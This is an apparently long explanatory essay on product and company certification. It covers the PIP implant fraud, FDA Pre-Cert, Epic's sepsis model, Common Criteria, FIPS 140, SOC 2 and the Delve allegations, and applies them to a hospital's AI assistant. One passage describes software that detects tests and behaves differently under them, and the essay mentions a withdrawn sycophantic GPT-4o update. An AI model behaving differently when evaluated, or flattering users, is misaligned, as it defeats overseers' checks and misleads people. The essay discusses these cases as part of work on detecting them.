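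In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence admitted 13,456 claims and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 to each woman for anxiety (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected another 6,205 claims because the women's documents did not show that their implants were the model TÜV had certified. Two years later the same court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

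The French dispute was mainly about what counts as a warning sign. TÜV argued that it had to compare purchases with production only if something already suggested a problem with the gel. It also said the comparison was difficult, because PIP bought seven other silicone gels from NuSil and auditors would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders. These arguments have some merit, but a duty to investigate suspicious figures is of little use if nobody has to check them.

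The Cour de cassation answered that the auditors had reviewed the purchasing records, and that a year without any purchases of the only approved gel was an obvious anomaly. It justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. A call to NuSil would also have been enough to confirm that the implants contained something else. The Paris court had held TÜV liable only from September 2006, which was therefore too late in the case of one distributor. The Aix court had set the date too early, holding TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began.

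In its second judgment that day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld findings that the auditors had repeatedly recorded other serious problems, with sterilisation and the handling of complaints, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. TÜV's French subsidiary, whose staff worked on the audits, had also grown steadily closer to PIP and set the notified body's fees. This fits the evidence from American factory inspections that familiarity makes inspectors less effective.

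The finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties survived in both the Aix and Paris cases, although its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) correctly emphasises that the Cour de cassation quashed "part or all" of the appeal judgments. TÜV also points out that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud, but that does not rule out that it was also careless.

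TÜV describes its role as verifying the manufacturer's procedures, not testing the final products. Certifiers of quality systems usually claim to do only that, but many of the women would have been surprised to learn it.

### Unannounced audits and tests of samples

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, made such visits compulsory and has applied since May 2021.

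The regulation still allows manufacturers of Class III devices to use the quality system route, but adds checks that PIP would have found much harder to pass. As adopted in 2017, it requires an audit at least once a year and an unannounced one at least once every five years. During an unannounced audit, the notified body must test samples from the production line, or devices taken from the market, against the approved documents. For Class III devices, regular surveillance must also include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought match the quantities in the finished devices. A lead auditor should normally not attend audits at the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

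A company that started cheating the day after an unannounced visit could continue for almost five years before the next one, and PIP's fraud lasted only seven and a half years. Comparing quantities would probably have exposed the fraud sooner than a surprise visit, because the figures for 2004 were already extraordinary at that November's audit.

### Whether any scheme can stop deliberate fraud

One could object that PIP is an unfair test of quality systems, because a company determined to cheat will do so under any scheme. A lawyer for TÜV made the related point in TÜV Rheinland's *Information über Entscheidung in Berufungsverfahren in Paris* that it was not a notified body's task to uncover fraud.

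The objection is right about some product tests. PIP would have easily passed a type examination by submitting an implant filled with the approved gel. If TÜV had asked PIP to send a few more implants each year, PIP could have filled those with the approved gel too.

Cheating is much harder when the examiner chooses the sample. If half of the implants on the shelves contained the wrong gel and a notified body took five at random, there would be a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one of the five contained it. If PIP had used the wrong gel in only one implant in ten, the chance would fall to 41%, so a manufacturer that cheated this rarely could escape detection by small samples for some time. But PIP was using its own gel to save money, and it would have saved much less by using it in so few implants.

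The laboratory would also have needed to compare the filling with the gel in the approved design. If PIP's implants ruptured no more often than others for several years, a strength test alone might have found nothing. The quality system documents would have helped with the comparison, because they stated what the filling was supposed to be.

Simple direct tests would very probably have exposed PIP's fraud, though direct tests would not have stopped every fraud. PIP is one extreme case and does not show how often certified factories make dangerous products.

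### Identical copies and different configurations

One of the main reasons to visit a kettle factory is that kettles vary as tools wear out and suppliers change. Software doesn't have this problem, because copies of a model file are identical. Testing one copy therefore covers them all, and anyone who holds the file can use a short digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered it. In this respect, a buyer learns more from a type examination of a model than from one of a kettle.

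The hospital does not hold the file, however. It sends messages to the developer's computers and trusts that they run the version named in its contract. A developer could substitute another version by mistake or to save money, much as PIP changed its gel. Like UL, the hospital could check for substitutions. It could send the same few hundred invented messages every month without telling the developer which ones they are. A model's answers to the same message often vary, so a few differences would mean little, but a clear change in the proportion marked urgent would need an explanation.

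Software, unlike an implant, can also behave differently when tested. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed emissions tests of the product itself because they detected the tests and fully reduced their pollution only under test conditions. Researchers found the excess pollution by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The hospital should therefore make its invented messages look like real ones and also check a random sample of real messages.

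The greatest difference from manufacturing is that deployments of the same AI model can be configured differently. Two hospitals' assistants may share only the model, whereas two implants of the same type from an honest factory are nearly identical. A test at one hospital therefore can't be treated as a test of a random sample from a common production line. The closest equivalent among the EU modules is module G, the examination of a single product, which suits equipment built once for one customer. For the assistant, that would mean examining the configuration at the hospital using it. The developer's quality system and model tests could still shorten the work, as an approved design does for an aircraft.

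Almost the same comparison of quantities works for the hospital. Its website records how many messages patients send, and the nurses' system records how many they open. If the website received 312 messages over a weekend and the nurses had opened only 305 by Monday evening, seven patients are still waiting, regardless of what the certificate covers or which part of the system lost their messages.

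## Medical software: approving the company, the device or its use in one hospital

In 2017, seven years after PIP's fraud came to light, the FDA began to explore whether it could rely more on appraising companies that make medical software. It did so because these companies update their products much more often than makers of traditional devices do, and the FDA was working within a legal framework that Congress had created in 1976.

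### The Pre-Cert pilot

Lenz (2022) explains in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that under Pre-Cert, short for precertification, the FDA would first appraise a company's culture and working methods, then decide whether each of its products needed a review before sale. Any review would be shorter than usual, and the FDA would monitor the product's performance in use.

More than 100 companies showed interest. The FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because a law on government paperwork requires agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more organisations identical questions.

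The pilot's final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gives the three premises behind it:

1. A company that consistently and rigorously applies appropriate processes for developing, monitoring and maintaining software produces safe and effective medical software.
2. Some of what the FDA reviews for each device describes the company's processes, and so applies to its other devices too.
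3. Making sure that a company keeps following and improving its processes can be more effective and efficient than reviewing the same information again for every device.

Few people would dispute that some paperwork is the same for all of a company's devices, but it is much less certain that good processes produce safe software. The hospital also assumes that they do when it relies on its developer's certificate. The pilot tested whether reviewers could reach sound decisions about a device when an appraisal of the company replaced some of the usual documents. It did not test the link between processes and safety by counting injuries or malfunctions.

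FDA staff went back to applications they had already decided and considered whether a summary of an appraisal could have replaced some of the software documents. The FDA also recruited companies with new applications and reviewed each product twice, once in the ordinary way and once using a mock package that combined the appraisal with a shortened file. Only the ordinary review counted towards the decision.

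In its progress report *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), FDA said that the information reviewers needed from the withheld software documents varied from one mock review to another. Reviewers could not do without the documents that connected a product's intended use to its clinical evaluation and performance. They could work with a bare statement that the company had passed its appraisal, or with a detailed report, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered.

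The appraisals began as visits of three or four days, and later relied more on evidence companies sent in advance, partly because of the Covid pandemic. The FDA collected 250 indicators and measures that companies use to check their own work, drawing on these appraisals, a public workshop and published research. It sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing (checking that an update has not broken something that worked before), releases, rollbacks, services, and security.

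The FDA found that it learned more about a company from such indicators than from its written procedures alone. Anyone buying from a certified AI developer can use them too. The hospital could ask its developer how many updates it had to withdraw in the past year and how quickly it noticed each problem. OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update would count as one.

But companies mostly kept measures of the software and how people used it. In 2020 the FDA reported that measures of whether a product improved anyone's health were harder to find. A company could fix every defect within a day and still sell an app that didn't improve its users' health.

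### What a company appraisal could not replace

The FDA concluded that appraising companies could not replace device-by-device review of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". The wording leaves room for exceptions, but the agency probably did not have many in mind, since it could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Lenz takes the finding to mean that devices in Class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, still need a review before sale, even if the company exceeds the standard rules on good manufacturing practice.

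The FDA's reason was that medical software varies widely in purpose and technology. Suppose a company makes one app that recommends insulin doses and another that detects irregular heartbeats. The same engineers may test both with the same tools, but a clinical trial of the insulin app is no evidence that the other app can detect an irregular heartbeat.

The FDA still wanted to use company appraisals for devices at every level of risk, so that it could review fewer devices individually and focus those reviews on cybersecurity, clinical data and whatever else an appraisal cannot reveal. It said it lacked the legal authority to run such a system and that Congress would have to grant it.

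The law also limited the pilot. The FDA could formally use the new approach only for De Novo applications, a route for new kinds of device, so it had few devices to test. Any special requirements it set for a participant's device would also have applied to later equivalents from companies outside the pilot. It could not make participants hand over more information than existing law required, although they volunteered a good deal. And because the FDA had not fixed its criteria in advance, the results of the appraisals were too vague for regulatory decisions.

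The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson thought the FDA should have foreseen the legal problem, since he had warned about it early on. Al-Faruque (2022) notes in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that such appraisals also favour established companies, which have more of a record to show, so a start-up with an excellent device might do badly.

The pilot covered few devices and had no data on patients, so its main finding is a judgement by experienced reviewers rather than a measured effect. The finding is still fairly credible, because the FDA had hoped to do fewer device reviews and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for them. The pilot also does not show that appraisals are useless, and FDA inspections of device factories can in fact help predict recalls.

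### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Even good evidence about a device may not hold in a particular hospital. Epic Systems, a software company whose electronic records cover more than half of American patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in healthcare. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, so the model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is high.

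Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. Epic's own tests had given figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but these are not FDA findings.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. With the alert set to a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

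Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that only about 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The model would have been most valuable for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. It identified 183 of them, or 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two teams had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A case that a doctor had already noticed could therefore count as a successful prediction. The Michigan researchers excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

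*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) shows how much this timing matters in a later analysis of 77,000 adults at the same institution. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used its scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up signs in the records that doctors already thought the patient might have sepsis.

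The hospital could easily make the same mistake with its assistant if it tests it on last year's messages but lets it search the records as they are today. The record of the woman with the swollen calf will by then include her diagnosis of a blood clot, so the assistant will look more capable than it is. The software team has to limit each search to what the record contained when the message arrived.

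Results also differed between hospitals. Researchers compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters, and found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Sepsis may be harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across published validations. Researchers at Northwell Health combined the evidence on several of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model (TechTarget).

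### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and lets each health system train the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four large American health systems, all of which had trained it locally.

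| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded because there was no blood count in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, which this time was reasonably close to the middle of the sites' results, although only Oregon's fell within Epic's range. A developer that takes criticism seriously can evidently improve its product for many hospitals at once.

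But the four sites needed very different alert thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, its staff would have had many more alerts to handle. Each hospital needed data from its own patients to find the right threshold.

The last row of the table depends on the speed of each hospital's laboratory as well as on the model. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could not have given a reliable early warning for any of them.

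Staff still have to deal with many false alarms: they would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because doctors could see the alerts during the study and may have ordered more of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

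Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of doctors seeing the alerts by running a silent trial at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. They trained the new version on about 250,000 earlier encounters, then had it score patients from March to August 2024 without showing staff the results. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

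Those averages include many easy cases, because about 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department and hardly any of them had sepsis. Under the definition that gave an AUROC of 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, where it matters more to tell who has sepsis.

The hospital could run a silent trial of its own. For several weeks, the assistant would sort messages in the background while the nurses continued to open every message. Many messages will be about appointment times, which almost any system would sort correctly, so the hospital should separately check how well the assistant sorts messages that mention symptoms.

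Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Approving future changes in advance

Retraining creates a difficulty for regulators because it changes the device they approved. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA explained in a webinar that the legal basis for these plans, section 515C of the federal law on medical devices, covers every type of device.

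FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for a device that uses AI describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer must follow the authorised plan exactly. It needs to make a new submission if a change is not in the plan or the new version fails the plan's tests, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

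A hypothetical maker of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain it every year on each hospital's data. The company would test each new version on 5,000 recent stays at that hospital and release it only if it caught at least 80% of sepsis cases without raising more false alarms than before. A version that passed could go into use immediately, but the company would have to apply to the FDA again to extend the alert to children.

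In such a plan the FDA approves a process, as it had hoped to do in Pre-Cert, but the process applies to one device and comes with a list of changes and a pass mark. Thompson, the lawyer who criticised Pre-Cert, told Al-Faruque in 2022 that this model was "rather good" and that the FDA could use much of it under existing law.

A plan's value depends on whether the manufacturer chose the right tests. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had passed the company's own evaluations, and the update could have passed a badly written plan just as easily. The plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If the hospital changes laboratories, merges with a cancer centre or stops recording a vital sign, the device may work less well even though its software has not changed.

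### Checking AI after installation

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that changes in patients, clinical practice, input data, users' behaviour and the way staff fit a device into their work can affect the device's performance. Manufacturers mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which the FDA says are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked companies and hospitals how they monitor devices in use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance declines. The request was for discussion and imposed no new duties.

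In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, as the hospital's assistant does. It covers evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the idea.

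If the hospital's assistant counted as a medical device, its place on the first scale would depend on how the nurses work, which the developer could not determine from the model. The nurses read every draft before it goes out, which suggests that the assistant has little independence. But they open routine messages only on the next working day, so over a weekend nobody reviews the assistant's decision that a message can wait.

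Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA intends to issue guidance on AI, among other subjects, in the 2027 fiscal year. Groups representing hospitals and doctors are trying to influence that guidance. They want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

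They have a point, since a small hospital may not employ anyone who could run a validation study, and the maker knows far more about the software. But a maker can be legally responsible for performance and still need each hospital's data to measure it. Epic knew its own model best, yet its figures did not match what Michigan later found.

ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, said in November 2026 that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and it is looking for hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device out of use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The hospital needs to decide this before it installs the assistant. Otherwise, nurses on a Friday night may not know whether they are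 allowed to switch it off.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has given them more direction than the FDA has. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025). Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, warns that fitting even an FDA-approved tool into a hospital's work can disrupt established processes and lead to errors.

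The guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool for its intended use, and whether they will validate it on a sample representative of the place where it will be used. After installation, hospitals should test the tool regularly, compare its outputs with known answers, and check more often if it influences clinical decisions. They should also agree with the supplier on who will monitor the tool, and have a way to learn about updates that call for an extra check. This advice is voluntary but sensible, and much of it would have exposed the original sepsis model's weaknesses sooner.

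In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate for healthcare organisations that use AI responsibly. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, transparency and training. The programme does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman adds that it does not certify appropriate uses of those products either. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced that it was the first health network to earn the certificate (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026)).

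This certificate is more relevant to patients than the developer's, because it concerns the hospital that treats them. But a large hospital may use dozens of AI tools, and one certificate covers how it manages all of them. If the hospital with the message assistant applied, the assessors could confirm that somebody was responsible for monitoring the assistant. Patients would benefit more if the assessors also asked that person how many urgent messages the assistant had marked as routine last month, and how the hospital had counted them.

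## Cybersecurity: certificates tied to a version and its settings

Like the hospital, a government agency can't take apart every firewall it installs. Since about 2000, many buyers of IT products have relied on the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). A Common Criteria certificate names one version of a product and the settings in which a laboratory tested it, so it is far more specific than a certificate for a developer's management system. Other security schemes examine a company's services, a shop's payment network or a single government system.

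### From security target to certificate

The manufacturer first decides which part of the product the laboratory will examine. This part, called the target of evaluation, may leave out features that customers use every day. The manufacturer then writes the security target, a document that identifies the exact version, lists the security functions claimed for it, and records the manufacturer's assumptions about its surroundings, such as locked server rooms or honest administrators. Many security targets follow a protection profile, a published set of requirements for one category of product.

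The manufacturer chooses and pays an accredited laboratory to evaluate the product. The laboratory sets up the product by following the manufacturer's instructions, which should produce the evaluated configuration. It then tests the product against the security target, and a national authority reviews the work and issues the certificate. Traditionally, the certificate also states an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined more evidence about how the manufacturer designed, built and tested the product, but the product does not necessarily have more security functions. The American scheme has dropped the levels and now holds every product in a category to the same profile.

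The assumptions behind a certificate can exclude most of the difficult threats. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network camera whose certification report states that attackers cannot connect malicious devices to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface, where a buyer would expect an attack to start.

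Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, describes other gaps in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*. A manufacturer can leave password checking to the customer's own user directory, and evaluators then assume that this function works, without anyone testing it. In evaluations based on a protection profile, the search for vulnerabilities is narrower than buyers tend to imagine. The laboratory looks up publicly known flaws and tries to exploit any that might apply, as an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment would.

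Customers may also struggle to reach the evaluated configuration. According to Patel, the setup instructions sometimes omit steps, and some settings disappear when the device restarts. Patel's main recommendation is a command that lets administrators check whether a product is still in its evaluated configuration. The hospital's software team could write one for the assistant that compares the current model version, instructions, filters and permissions with a saved record of those the team tested.

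### Windows 2000 in October 2002

NIAP oversees these evaluations in the United States, and its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) shows how precise a certificate can be. The certificate covers three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and a fix numbered Q326886, on listed hardware. The laboratory installed five configurations, including a stand-alone workstation and a server in a managed network, and ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each. It added its own tests where it thought Microsoft's were missing or inadequate. The product met level 4 and an additional requirement that Microsoft have a systematic procedure for fixing flaws.

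The evaluation assumed "a relatively benign environment". It assumed that all users were authorised to see information at the same level of sensitivity, although some might try to get around the controls. It also assumed that administrators were competent and not malicious, that only authorised people could physically reach the machines, and that the whole network had a single management and followed the same security rules. The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* pointed out that adding a computer with another operating system would break these conditions. It quoted an anonymous security professional who thought the certified setup was "still a far cry from most installations".

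NIAP stated that its report was neither an endorsement nor a warranty. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* explained that the certified settings were specifically aimed at achieving certification, and advised customers to test them thoroughly on their own infrastructure before adopting them.

In July 2003, less than nine months after the report, Microsoft released a patch for a critical flaw in Windows 2000, which the Blaster worm began to exploit in August. Administrators were right to install the patch, because the certified version was exposed to the worm, but doing so left them with a version the report did not cover. The authorities can extend a certificate to cover a minor update, but Patel observes that they work more slowly than attackers do.

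AI makes this harder. A security target for a firewall can list the encryption methods the firewall supports, and a laboratory can test each one. Nobody can write such a list for a model, because it learned its behaviour from data, and Patel notes that people discover its characteristic failures rather than specify them. For software that changes every week, Patel mentions two possible approaches. Certifiers could approve the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change.

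Neither approach is ready for use, and the first would bring back much of the uncertainty of process certification. The second resembles the hospital's fixed rule for patients who have recently had surgery, which would keep working no matter how often the developer replaced the model.

### Cryptographic modules and approved modes

FIPS 140 is a North American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, creates keys and signs documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with a Canadian agency. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography. Each certificate lists the module's versions and the systems on which a laboratory tested it.

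Many modules can also run in modes that the standard does not approve, for example with an obsolete algorithm, and the validation does not apply in those modes. If a supplier advertises "FIPS-validated encryption", the hospital still has to check that its server runs a validated version in the approved mode. Some modules have an indicator that shows whether the approved mode is on. The edition of the standard also matters, because NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date to move certificates under the old edition, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list.

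NIST also issues certificates for individual algorithms, and Patel describes frequent mismatches between these certificates and the products that rely on them. A certificate may cover the right software library but not the key size the product uses, or the laboratory may have tested the library on a different processor. Sometimes the certificate is older than the latest patch.

A manufacturer can also misuse a certified part. In 2019 researchers found that they could work out the private key of the Athena IDProtect smartcard by timing it as it signed messages. The card was certified under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, and its cryptographic toolkit had its own Common Criteria certificate. The toolkit offered a secure set of functions and a fast set, and its public security target described the fast set as unprotected against a related kind of attack. Janovsky and colleagues report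 that the card's makers had probably chosen the fast set by mistake. Evaluators had examined the finished card twice and missed the problem.

### Vulnerabilities in certified products

The sec-certs project, run by Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University, collects the public documents behind these certificates and compares them with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. The researchers linked 362 (7%) of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, current and archived, to at least one vulnerability. The real proportion is probably higher, because their software found a matching product record for only 684 certificates, and smartcard makers, who hold about a third of all certificates, seldom report flaws to that database.

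About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so no evaluator could have looked them up. The other 41% were already public. Some of the affected products may have included a fix when they were certified, but the certification documents do not record whether they did.

Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws, but not clearly fewer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between a product's level and the average severity of its vulnerabilities was −0.28. The correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which could easily be chance. Stricter requirements for vulnerability assessment and version tracking had the strongest links with lower severity, at about −0.35. The requirement for a procedure to fix flaws, which Windows 2000 had met, had no such link, perhaps because companies with good procedures publish more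 of the flaws they find.

These results give some support to the view that careful evaluation prevents the worst mistakes. They don't show that certified products are safer than uncertified ones, because the researchers compared certified products only with one another. The researchers also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the target of evaluation. A certifier could fairly object to that, though the customer has to run the whole product.

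The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates, the documents that extend a certificate to a slightly changed product. One dealt with a vulnerable feature by changing the instructions so that customers would leave it switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Several included a claim that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, with the reasons given in a report that customers cannot see.

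Certified products often contain other certified products. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of trust* that 62% of certified smartcards and similar devices relied on at least one other certified product. Seventy-seven certified products relied directly or indirectly on a chip from the German company Infineon, more than on any other part. That chip came with a software library containing the ROCA flaw, which let attackers calculate some private keys from the matching public keys.

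Estonia's national identity cards used the same library on a different Infineon chip. In June 2017 all EU member states received an Austrian company's incident report, but the report named two products from another supplier, and the Estonian government did not realise its own cards had the flaw. It found out in September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards. Hospitals that share a model could miss a warning in the same way if they don't know which version they run or which other suppliers' products contain it.

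### SOC 2 reports and the customer's share of the work

Service providers, such as cloud companies, often give their customers a SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* explains that an independent accountant examines the provider's controls over customers' data, under standards from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The report can cover security, availability, reliable processing, confidentiality and privacy. It contains management's description of the system and the accountant's opinion. A Type II report also describes the accountant's tests of the controls over a period and their results. A hospital can therefore learn more from a SOC 2 report than from an ISO certificate.

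The report also lists complementary user entity controls, which the accounting firm Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* defines as activities the service company expects customers to carry out to complement its own controls. According to Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, SOC 2 reports in a 2024 benchmark listed 8.9 of them on average. One might be to close the accounts of staff who leave. If the hospital forgets to do this, a former nurse can still read patients' messages, even though everything in the developer's SOC 2 report remains true.

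A company may also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). Accountants call this the carve-out method. If the model's developer rents computers from a cloud provider, the hospital may also need the provider's report, which has its own list of tasks for customers.

### The allegations against Delve

In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reported that accountants feared software vendors promising a SOC 2 report within weeks, or even hours, were pushing auditors to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's management system, described vendors' reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the firms that produce such reports, but much more specific allegations followed in March.

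The claims about fabricated evidence came from an anonymous former client of Delve, DeepDelver (2026), who also alleged in *Delve* that the start-up wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. A leaked spreadsheet linked to hundreds of Delve clients' reports. According to IANS, an analysis found almost identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion, with the same word missing from one sentence.

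Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve does not issue compliance reports, that licensed auditors independently test the controls and write the final opinions, and that its documents are templates for customers to complete. It also argues that reports based on the same standards naturally resemble one another. That reasonably explains some of the overlap, since accountants normally use standard wording for their opinions. The repeated mistake shows that somebody copied text, but auditors may still have tested the controls. The more serious allegation, which using templates would not justify, is that conclusions existed before the observation period had ended.

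Delve's founders repeated their denial on 3 April, calling the posts "a coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news monitor, Delve also said it would drop substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free new audits, and its chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

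The accounting profession has since responded to the general problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in May 2026 the AICPA alerted the accountants who review other firms' work to the issue. A firm's SOC 2 engagements breach professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not consider each client's own risks. Reviewers who see signs of this will often need to compare about five engagements, because a single file may look normal. A hospital usually sees one report from each supplier, so it would also have difficulty detecting the problem.

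### Target's assessment in September 2013

Shops that accept payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies created in 2004. Large retailers undergo a yearly assessment of the systems in their own network that store, process or transmit card data, and of anything connected to those systems. The assessment therefore examines a real installation rather than a product in a laboratory.

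The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Between 27 November and 15 December, thieves took the details of about 40 million payment cards from its shops. Staff of a US Senate committee reported in March 2014 that the thieves had stolen a password from a refrigeration contractor with access to Target's network, then moved from less sensitive systems to the ones that handled cards. Target did not act in time on several alarms from its security software.

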